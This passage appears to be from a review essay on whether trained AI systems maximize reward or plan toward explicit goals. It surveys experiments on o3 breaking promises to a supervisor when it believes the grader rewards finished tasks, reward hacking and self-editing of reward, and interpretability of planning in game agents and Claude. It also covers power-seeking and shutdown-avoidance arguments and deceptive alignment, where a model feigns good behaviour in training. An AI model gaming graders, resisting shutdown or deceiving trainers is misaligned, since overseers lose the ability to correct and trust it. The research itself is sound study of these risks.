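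They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law grew as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want finished tasks. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

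| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce pursuit of reward. A fixed habit of finishing tasks, or of keeping promises, would give similar figures in both columns. The last cell comes close to Turner's test, because when the model believed the grade depended on something else, it usually gave up a task that its leaders supposedly wanted finished. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, which would lower the figures in both columns but would not explain why the gap between them grew during training.

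The experiment with Redwood's two test-rewriting models supports the same conclusion. On short Python tasks, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the version trained to hack and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something more general than rewriting tests.

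Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. The o3 results come from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may change a model in other ways. A rule such as "do what the grader likes" would also be enough to produce the results, so the model need not add up future rewards or compare plans the way AIXI's equation does.

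In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, then tested it on a new one in which it could edit its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1 percent of trials. AIXI would do so every time once it was confident that the edit would work.

Rewarding a model for hacking can also change behavior that earns no reward. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, in which training that rewarded overt hacking made models behave worse in unrelated situations. Training instructions that permit the exploit reduce this effect, even though the exploit earns the same reward. These results fit Turner's account better than AIXI's, since what a network learns from a reward seems to depend on what it was doing when the reward came and how it understood that behavior.

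### Networks that learn as AIXI learns

AIXI is also a theory of learning, and trained networks can resemble it closely in this respect. It is *Bayes-optimal*, which means it makes the best possible use of the evidence to maximize expected reward, given the weights it initially assigns to possible environments. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary training can produce such an agent for a small set of environments.

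"Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents" reports experiments with recurrent networks trained on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In a typical gambling task, the network had 20 pulls to divide between two slot machines whose chances of paying out changed at the start of every game. Reward was used to adjust the network's weights during training. The network also received its previous action and reward as inputs, which gave it evidence about the machines within each game. After training, the weights were fixed, but the network could still learn during a game by changing its memory.

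The optimal player of this game needs to remember only each machine's number of wins and losses. If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, a machine with three wins and one loss has an estimated rate of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. The player must also weigh that estimate against what it could learn from the other machine, as AIXI did in the three-cycle example. The trained networks earned almost the same reward as the optimal player, and all ten training runs converged on the optimal player's behavior.

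Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the optimal player's counts, and found that the optimal player made almost exactly the same choices from the translated counts. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the network stores unnecessary detail. For example, a win, a loss and a win give the same counts as a loss and two wins, but may leave the network's memory in different states. In the gambling tasks, even untrained networks often had memories that translated well, because they retain a record of all their inputs, so the match in choices is a necessary part of the evidence.

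Policy-gradient training produced agents that maximize expected reward over a known range of environments and respond to observed reward much as AIXI would, which is a success for the expected-utility model. Nothing in the results requires the agents to build a tree of plans as AIXI does, because training can fit a rule that maps counts directly to actions. None of the games offered a delusion box, so they don't show whether such an agent would tamper with its reward. Training on many tasks also doesn't always produce Bayes-optimal agents. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) altered the training procedure and obtained agents that responded to risk and to their own ignorance in ways that a Bayes-optimal agent does not.

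AIXI's predictions come from Solomonoff's theory, which covers every computable environment. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate these predictions. They generated random programs in a language with only seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. This sampling favors short programs, as Solomonoff's weights do. The networks' predictions would converge to Solomonoff's given unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, if the limits on the programs' length, running time and output were also gradually lifted.

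Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. A separate experiment used a simpler family of sequences for which a practical Bayes-optimal predictor exists. The largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched that predictor. Transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did slightly better at algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

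Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 256 symbols. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024, although an older type of recurrent network did better. The researchers could not guarantee that any of the networks had learned a universal method, and they trained only predictors, which take no actions and seek no reward.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much a small imperfection can cost. Suppose that a network's average prediction loss is within η bits of the ideal predictor's, and that an environment has weight w in the training data. The network's total squared error in that environment is at most of order

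log(1/w) + η/w

The first term is the ideal predictor's error, and the second is the error added by approximation. If η is 0.01 and w is one quarter, the second term is only 0.04. If w is one in a million, the first term is about 20, but the second is 10,000. Li and Teng proved that errors of this size can occur. A network might predict perfectly until it meets a rare opening sequence and then guess at random for thousands of symbols. Its average loss would hardly change because the opening is so rare. The extra error, averaged over environments in proportion to their training weights, is only of order η.

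A network can therefore match the ideal on nearly everything it was trained on and still behave quite differently from AIXI in a rare situation. The theorem is about prediction, but the same difficulty applies to tests of reward-seeking. Few training tasks give a network an easy way to take control of its own reward, so near-optimal performance on the other tasks is weak evidence of what it would do if it had that opportunity.

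## Do trained networks search over an explicit objective?

A network can match an ideal agent's choices without building a tree of plans, so researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it plans. A network would fit the planner picture as well as STRIPS does if it passed four tests:

- Candidates: it generates more than one possible action or plan.
- Consequences: it works out what each candidate would lead to.
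- Choice: it picks a candidate because that candidate scores well.
- Objective: the goal or scoring function sits in an identifiable place, and altering it redirects the search.

The evidence comes mostly from probes of a network's internal activity and from interventions that alter it. Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that a probe trained to detect whether a chess king is safe may instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in another format.

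### Agents that push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues built a network for this game that passes its memory of the board through the same three layers three times before each move. They trained it on reward alone, without programming in a model of the game or a search procedure, yet it rivaled MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

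The network's solve rate also rose by 4.7 percent when it processed the opening position ten times before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the extra computation helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels that require foresight with the first few boxes. Planning would explain this, but so might pattern recognition that takes several steps to converge.

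Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, and did far better than probes given the board instead. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

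Bush and colleagues then edited the routes. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added a signal for "never" to the squares of the short route and a signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random signals of similar size worked at most about a third of the time. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes read off by the probes predicted its behavior steadily better. Extra time therefore improves the plan, which is harder to explain by pattern recognition alone.

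This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is a set of examples. In one, the agent first plans a direct route that a wall blocks, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network keeps several grids of numbers for each direction, which they call path channels. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right. The plan develops like this:

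1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on a few squares of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

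In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes first appeared with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Erasing the state that the 59 path channels carried from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 58 percent, compared with 11 percent for the other 37 channels.

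So the agent generates candidates, at least as pieces of routes. It also works out some of their consequences, since the weights that extend a path encode where a push will move a box. It then takes the strongest path, which is a kind of choice by score, although Taufeeque and colleagues found that the competition between paths favors some directions over others.

The objective is harder to find. The network stores the positions of the targets, but these come from the screen, and they specify where the boxes should go on the current level rather than what counts as success. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so a good scoring function would penalize long routes, but the path channels do not. The agent tends to take short routes because a short path connects to its target sooner and suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.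 This tendency is part of how the search runs, so there is no stored number that could be changed to remove it.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, with the path channels as its learned value function. That is a generous reading of the 2019 definition, which requires an explicit objective. Nobody has shown that one could give this agent a new objective, such as pushing boxes into corners, and have the same machinery plan for it.

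### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Its *policy network* can also play without the search. It takes in a position, passes it once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether this single pass takes future moves into account.

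The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. They found that the square of the third move, h4 in the example, mattered far more than it should if the network considered only the present position. Replacing its numbers in one of the later layers lowered the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential square not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration was equivalent to a drop to only about 37 percent.

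Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The network therefore computes the consequences of moves, at least along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

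A network can consider alternatives without choosing the best one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer has the solution but the network ends up playing a different move, sometimes missing an immediate checkmate. Look-ahead works normally in these "forgotten" puzzles. Most of the solutions begin with or lead to a sacrifice, and the last layers shift the network toward safer moves.

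Leela's network can also estimate a player's chances of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. The network produces these ratings only when it is given the resulting positions, so they were not already available when it chose its move. But a planner that scored its candidate moves this way would have played the correct one. The training procedure does not explain the mistakes either, because the search that the network learns to imitate would have put 93 percent of its weight on the correct move.

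Sandmann and colleagues came closest to testing the objective when they altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. The altered network solved 72 percent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. This shows that the network's preferences can be shifted, but a general preference for safety is only one influence on its choice of move. No one has found a part of the network that stores the goal of winning the game.

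### Answers learned in advance

Another chess program shows how well a network can play without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, an engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a network to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

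The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its results against other programs were as follows.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
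| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memory can't explain these results, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) has a name for what the network does. A *direct* optimizer calculates the best answer afresh in each situation s:

a = argmaxₐ U(s, a)

An *amortized* optimizer learns a function f in advance from many situations sᵢ with good answers yᵢ, by choosing the weights φ that make its errors small:

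φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ loss(f_φ(sᵢ), yᵢ)

In a new situation, an amortized optimizer only evaluates its learned function f. It is called amortized because a large computation done beforehand is spread over many later uses. In the chess project, Stockfish's estimates took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor, and the network trained on them then made each judgment in one pass.

Given more time, a direct optimizer can search deeper and find a move unlike any it has played before. An amortized optimizer is only as good as its generalization from the training data. It is also harder to redirect, because the objective is part of what the network learned. To make a tree search lose as fast as possible, a programmer can change the score at the ends of the branches. Making Ruoss and colleagues' program choose the move with the *lowest* predicted chance of winning would not work as well,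 because each prediction is for a player who goes back to trying to win on the next move.

By the four tests, that program generates candidates and chooses among them by score, but hand-written code does both. The network summarizes the consequences, and may or may not work them out by looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. A program without search can therefore contain a network that does something like search. Millidge described the question of mesa-optimizers as whether training an amortized optimizer ever produces a direct optimizer inside it. He thought this would be difficult in a network with a fixed number of steps and no loops, but Leela's policy network is of this type and does some look-ahead.

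### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but there is evidence that at least one plans beyond the next word. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of an unrelated word, such as "green", it wrote a line that made sense with that ending.

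This is clear evidence that the model represents candidates and that a plan governs its later actions. Like Bush and colleagues' experiments on Sokoban, the experiment alters the plan rather than the objective. It does not show that the model composes a line for each possible ending and chooses the one that reads better, so the consequences and choice tests remain open. The model may have used "rabbit" just because it fits a line about a carrot. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this type hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights covers every input.

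### Plans written out as text

Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, can put the steps of a search in writing. Asked to book the cheapest flight, such a model might list three flights, add the baggage fees, compare the totals and book the one with the lowest. The objective is in the prompt, so if the user writes "earliest" instead of "cheapest", the same model will book a different flight. A reader of the forum post *searching for searching for search* observed that a model told to list ten options, rate them and pick the best is already searching. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* similarly treats written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization.

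Writing also lets a transformer get past the fixed number of steps in a single pass, because the model reads its own text back in and can continue for as many passes as the task needs. In one early experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had to pick the best item from a list. Both did best when they could reason in writing, and neither could pick it from memory when limited to a few words. Agents that use tools also don't need to predict every consequence of their actions. A coding agent can try a repair, run the tests and undo the change if they fail.

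The written comparison may not determine which flight the model books. The model could choose a flight immediately and write a comparison to match. Researchers can test this by editing the text. If they change the cheapest flight's total from $210 to $310 halfway through and the model still books that flight, the comparison did not determine its choice. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023, cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. How often the final answer changed varied greatly between tasks. The text is more likely to matter when a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, because the model then needs the text to work through intermediate steps.

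Training might also turn direct optimization into amortized optimization, so that a model immediately produces answers it previously had to work out in writing. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought, with reinforcement learning training the model on the successful chains. This resembles how Leela's network learns from tree search.

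The goal in a prompt acts as an explicit objective only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it. In STRIPS, the goal formula is the whole objective. But in the promise-keeping experiment on OpenAI's o3, the model's behavior on the same task depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. Evidently the prompt held only part of the objective, and the rest was in the weights, where nobody can read it.

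| System | Candidates | Consequences | Choice by score | Objective one can swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | yes, as pieces of routes | partly | partly, strongest path wins | not shown |
| Leela's policy network | some evidence | yes, in some positions | not shown | not shown |
| Ruoss and colleagues' program | yes, in hand-written code | summarized in one estimate | yes, in hand-written code | no, it would need retraining |
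| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhyming | yes | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Reasoning model's written plan | yes | yes | yes, if the text drives the action | partly, through the prompt |

### Does training favor search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that training would favor search because a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of responses. Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He argued that programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. The shortest program for a task is often a crude search. For example, a program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes very little code but an enormous amount of time.

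A network's size fixes the amount of computation in advance, perhaps at 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. If evaluating one candidate properly takes 10 steps, the network can evaluate only five in succession. It could evaluate several in parallel, but each would get a smaller share of the computation in every step. The same computation might be more useful for applying rules that produce a decent answer directly. Vendrov expected networks to resemble a thermostat more than a tree search.

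His argument concerns only search, so he allowed that training might still produce goal-directed controllers of the type Demski described. He also allowed that some problems, such as randomly generated mazes, have so few regularities that there may be no shortcut to learn. He thought human evolution was a poor guide, because a genome is small and so favors compact designs, while a modern network has plenty of weights.

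John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that people were picturing search too narrowly. He defines it as any process that takes a goal from a wide range of possible goals and returns a plan that achieves it. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so they pick a time first and then choose whichever store is nearby. If they're buying frozen food, they may also want to go straight home afterward, which narrows the choice further. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without the person having to consider them one by one.

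Wentworth also explained that good shortcuts could come from *relaxing* a problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and solving what is left. For example, a driver who ignores the road network gets the straight-line distance to the destination, which is the kind of estimate that A* search needs. Since relaxation works on many different problems, a network that learned it would be able to search efficiently on all of them. One of Wentworth's readers added that agents keep meeting new situations, where memorized responses don't help.

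Vendrov found the point about relaxation strong and wrote that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside networks, but he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought training favors small weights, which is different from favoring short descriptions. If GPT-3 were equivalent to a short program, he reasoned, engineers should be able to shrink it by a factor of 10 or 100, but in practice they managed about 2 before its performance collapsed. Another reader, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of 2 is already a lot and that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly the same thing, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

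Part of the disagreement is about what the word "search" means. Wentworth's definition would cover a method that solves a set of equations step by step without considering any wrong answers, at least if it worked for a wide enough range of problems. Vendrov wouldn't call that search, and it would fail the candidates test. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to detect search by looking for rejected plans. NicholasKees and janus noted that a network might instead search through constraints, such as the threats in a chess position, and never represent a complete candidate.

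They also gave a reason to expect less search in transformers than in other networks. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so each repetition of a procedure needs its own part of the network, as in Christiano's circuits, and training has to discover each copy separately. Vendrov similarly thought that Wentworth's argument from the repetitive structure of search applied only to networks with loops. The Sokoban agent is close to the best case for learned search because it has such loops and plays on a grid where the same rules hold on every square, so its weights for extending a path work everywhere.

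Despite this, transformers can learn some search. When researchers trained small ones to find connections in a graph, the networks searched outward from every point at once, and each layer extended the set of reachable points. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger networks did no better. Leela's look-ahead is evidence from a harder domain, although training a network to imitate the results of a tree search favors look-ahead unusually strongly. We can't infer much from either result about how often a language model searches within a single pass. *searching for searching for search*, mostly written in 2022 and published later, expresses doubt that looking for search is worthwhile, because the concept is so unclear.

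### Wrong goals without search

In 2019 and 2020 Matthew Barnett argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow to cover the danger it was meant to describe. He said people would hardly qualify, because no part of the brain seems to hold an objective function that the rest tries to maximize. He also argued that a small network that only reacts to its input can still learn the wrong goal. In his example, a game where the player collects keys to open chests, a network can learn to go to the nearest key. To an observer it will look as if the network is maximizing keys, even though it compares no plans. He suggested that researchers talk about "malign generalization" instead, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective does not.

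One reply defended the original concept with an example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Carol never does, and Bob spends an hour a day on it. Bob lives much as Carol does, but the prison's architect has to treat him like Alice, because an hour a day is enough to find a way past every lock. Similarly, a system that searches for a bad objective only occasionally may be nearly as dangerous as one that searches constantly. This is a good answer to the claim that people are not optimizers, but it does not address Barnett's key collector example.

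Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem, which they called *goal misgeneralization*, in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had always earned the same reward in training, as in Hubinger's mazes with the green arrow. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

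The experiment did not test for search, and search isn't needed to explain the result. A rule such as "run right and jump when something is in the way" would produce the same behavior without generating or scoring candidates. The agent remains competent and reliably ends up in the wrong place, so the rule isn't a malfunction in the usual sense.

A related experiment suggests that a network can pass the objective test without necessarily passing the other three. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's group had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers identified eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location, and by altering them they could partly steer the mouse to places they chose. The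 network had something like a stored goal, which they could edit without first finding a search.

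## Which predictions about risk depend on which picture?

The two pictures lead to different expectations about advanced AI. This section examines four claims: that capable systems will seek power whatever their final goals, that researchers could find a system's goal and replace it, that a system might behave well in training to protect a hidden goal, and that a network that does no search would be safe.

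### Power as a means to other goals

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) derives the claim about power from expected utility. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as its example.

1. The robot can rewrite its own software. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, but a change that altered its goal would spoil every later game. So it has a reason to study itself and to state its goal clearly before it changes anything.
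2. If its choices don't maximize expected utility, it can lose resources for nothing, like the traveler with circular preferences. Competitors punish only the inconsistencies they notice, while a robot that inspects its own design can also remove the others.
3. It ends up with an explicit utility function, and protects it because a robot with a different function would win fewer games.
4. A robot that someone has switched off wins no games, so it resists being switched off.
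5. More energy and computers mean more games, and its utility function gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from.

Omohundro said that this holds for any architecture, including neural networks and theorem provers. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might change its utility function to value revenge and reveal the change to rivals to deter them.

Step 2 relies on the utility picture and is open to Thornley's objection that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable. Steps 4 and 5 don't need the utility picture, because a planner also produces instrumental goals. The parent in the General Problem Solver example wants a car battery only to get a child to school. If the operators in STRIPS had "robot switched on" as a precondition, the program would likewise adopt that as a subgoal.

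Maximization adds a reason to keep raising the chance of success after finding a workable plan. Suppose a robot's plan to move a box has only a 95 percent chance of success because someone may switch the robot off. Disabling the switch raises the chance to 99 percent, and building a second robot raises it to 99.5 percent. A maximizer that values only the box's position takes both steps, whereas STRIPS stops at the first plan that achieves the goal according to its model.

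A maximizer that also values other things may stop early too. If disabling the switch loses it 0.1 on a scale where moving the box is worth 1, the gain of 0.04 is too small to make up for the loss. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point by saying that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that predictions of catastrophe need a much stronger premise than Omohundro's, namely that many systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

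This is a good objection to step 5, but it leaves open whether training gives networks the other values strongly enough. As evidence that language models would not pursue a goal at any cost, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people want, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do with a real opportunity.

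### Counting goals

Omohundro's argument is informal, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for environments with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. It defines a state's power as roughly the average reward an agent acting optimally could go on to get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead settle in whichever of two states is better, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such random numbers.

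The theorems compare actions by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the resulting reward functions favor each action. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of all those after another, at least as many of these reward functions favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

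*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It relies instead on *retargetability*, meaning that changing a parameter, such as a reward function, can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to another. In its example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The last column adds a program that always picks the second-best outcome.

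| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Second-best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | cherry |

Both programs survive in four cases out of six, although only one of them maximizes. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a program with no values that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of the six settings. In general, if each setting that leads to death can be converted into n settings that lead to survival, with no overlaps, then the survival settings outnumber the death settings by at least n to one. The theorem does not apply to a program that chooses death under every setting.

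This version of the prediction doesn't depend on either picture, since the program that reads a number has no utility function and does no search. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not get out of the first room, so changing its reward could not make it seek something outside. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game, so changing its reward can redirect it to many more places.

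The theorems are harder to apply to trained networks. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so a count of reward functions is not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good one. A network may also fail to pursue its reward at all, and Turner and Tadepalli could only speculate that different rewards would instill different goals. Taking resources from people also goes far beyond staying switched on, and Turner and colleagues offered it only as a conjecture.

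Thorstad shows that the count depends heavily on how one divides the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard those states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Turner himself later regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems, and blamed the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward.

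### Finding the goal and changing it

A user can redirect STRIPS by replacing one formula. John Wentworth proposed doing the same to a neural network in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would find the network's search process and its concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, then connect the two so that the search aims at that concept. They might have to repeat this throughout training to redirect a partly formed search before it could do harm.

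The proposal would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the *inner alignment* problem, the gap between the objective used in training and the one the model pursues. It would not solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing the right objective. Wentworth thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Of the four claims, this one depends most on the planner picture. It requires a search that works for many goals and a place where the current goal is stored. Rohin Shah doubted that networks would have either. He thought a network might consider ten plans, or even a million, but would do most of its work in deciding which plans to generate. If the rules for generating plans suit the old goal, changing how the network scores those plans will not make it good at pursuing a new one.

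Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps a route planner whatever the destination. Another reader gave the opposite example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose rules for judging who is winning would be little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. The proposal's prospects therefore depend on which kind of shortcut a given network mainly relies on.

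Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about retargeting search in people. Wentworth thought that someone with full access to a brain could do it, since people figure out how to do all sorts of assignments at work. But he added that most people rely mainly on stored responses, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would be very unlike a normal human. Shah thought that retargeting a person's search would not be easy.

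If a network's goal is spread through many heuristics, researchers can't replace it by editing a single place. They can still adjust the heuristics, as they did when they partly steered the mouse in the maze, but this shifts a tendency without guaranteeing where the system will end up. Partial knowledge of the network can also help in other ways, as in Shah's example of two AIs debating, where one points out that the other is thinking about how to make a pathogen. Another reader suggested that developers who discover a bad goal could retrain the model even if they can't edit it.

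Changing the prompt is a cruder way to retarget a model, but it already works on language models. Shah later agreed that it would keep working on near-future systems. He wrote that if it still worked on a superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. The promise-keeping experiment on o3 suggests that a prompt may hold only part of a model's objective, which is a reason for caution.

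### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a model *deceptively aligned* if it understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to a different goal. Suppose a model's goal is to collect keys, but training rewards it for opening chests. If it takes a key now, it gets one key, and training then changes its goal. If it opens chests until training ends, it might collect 100 keys afterward. Even if its goal has only a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, waiting yields 10 keys on average.

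The argument has several steps, which make different demands on the model.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training produces a goal that differs from the intended one | Goal-directed behavior is enough, as with the CoinRun agent |
| The goal covers what happens after the current task | A goal that stays the same over time, whether or not it is stored in one place |
| The model knows that training will change it if it scores badly | Knowledge of its situation, but no search |
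| It works out that scoring well now will serve its goal later | Predicting consequences and comparing them by that goal |
| It changes its behavior once the threat has passed | Recognizing the moment, which a fixed rule could do |

The fourth step needs planning and something that acts as a stored objective, because the model has to value the later keys while its behavior serves a different aim. A language model could do this reasoning in writing. The second step needs one part of the utility picture, consistent preferences over time. A model that searches thoroughly but whose objective changes every hour has no reason to give up a key today for 100 keys next year. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search produces this consistency.

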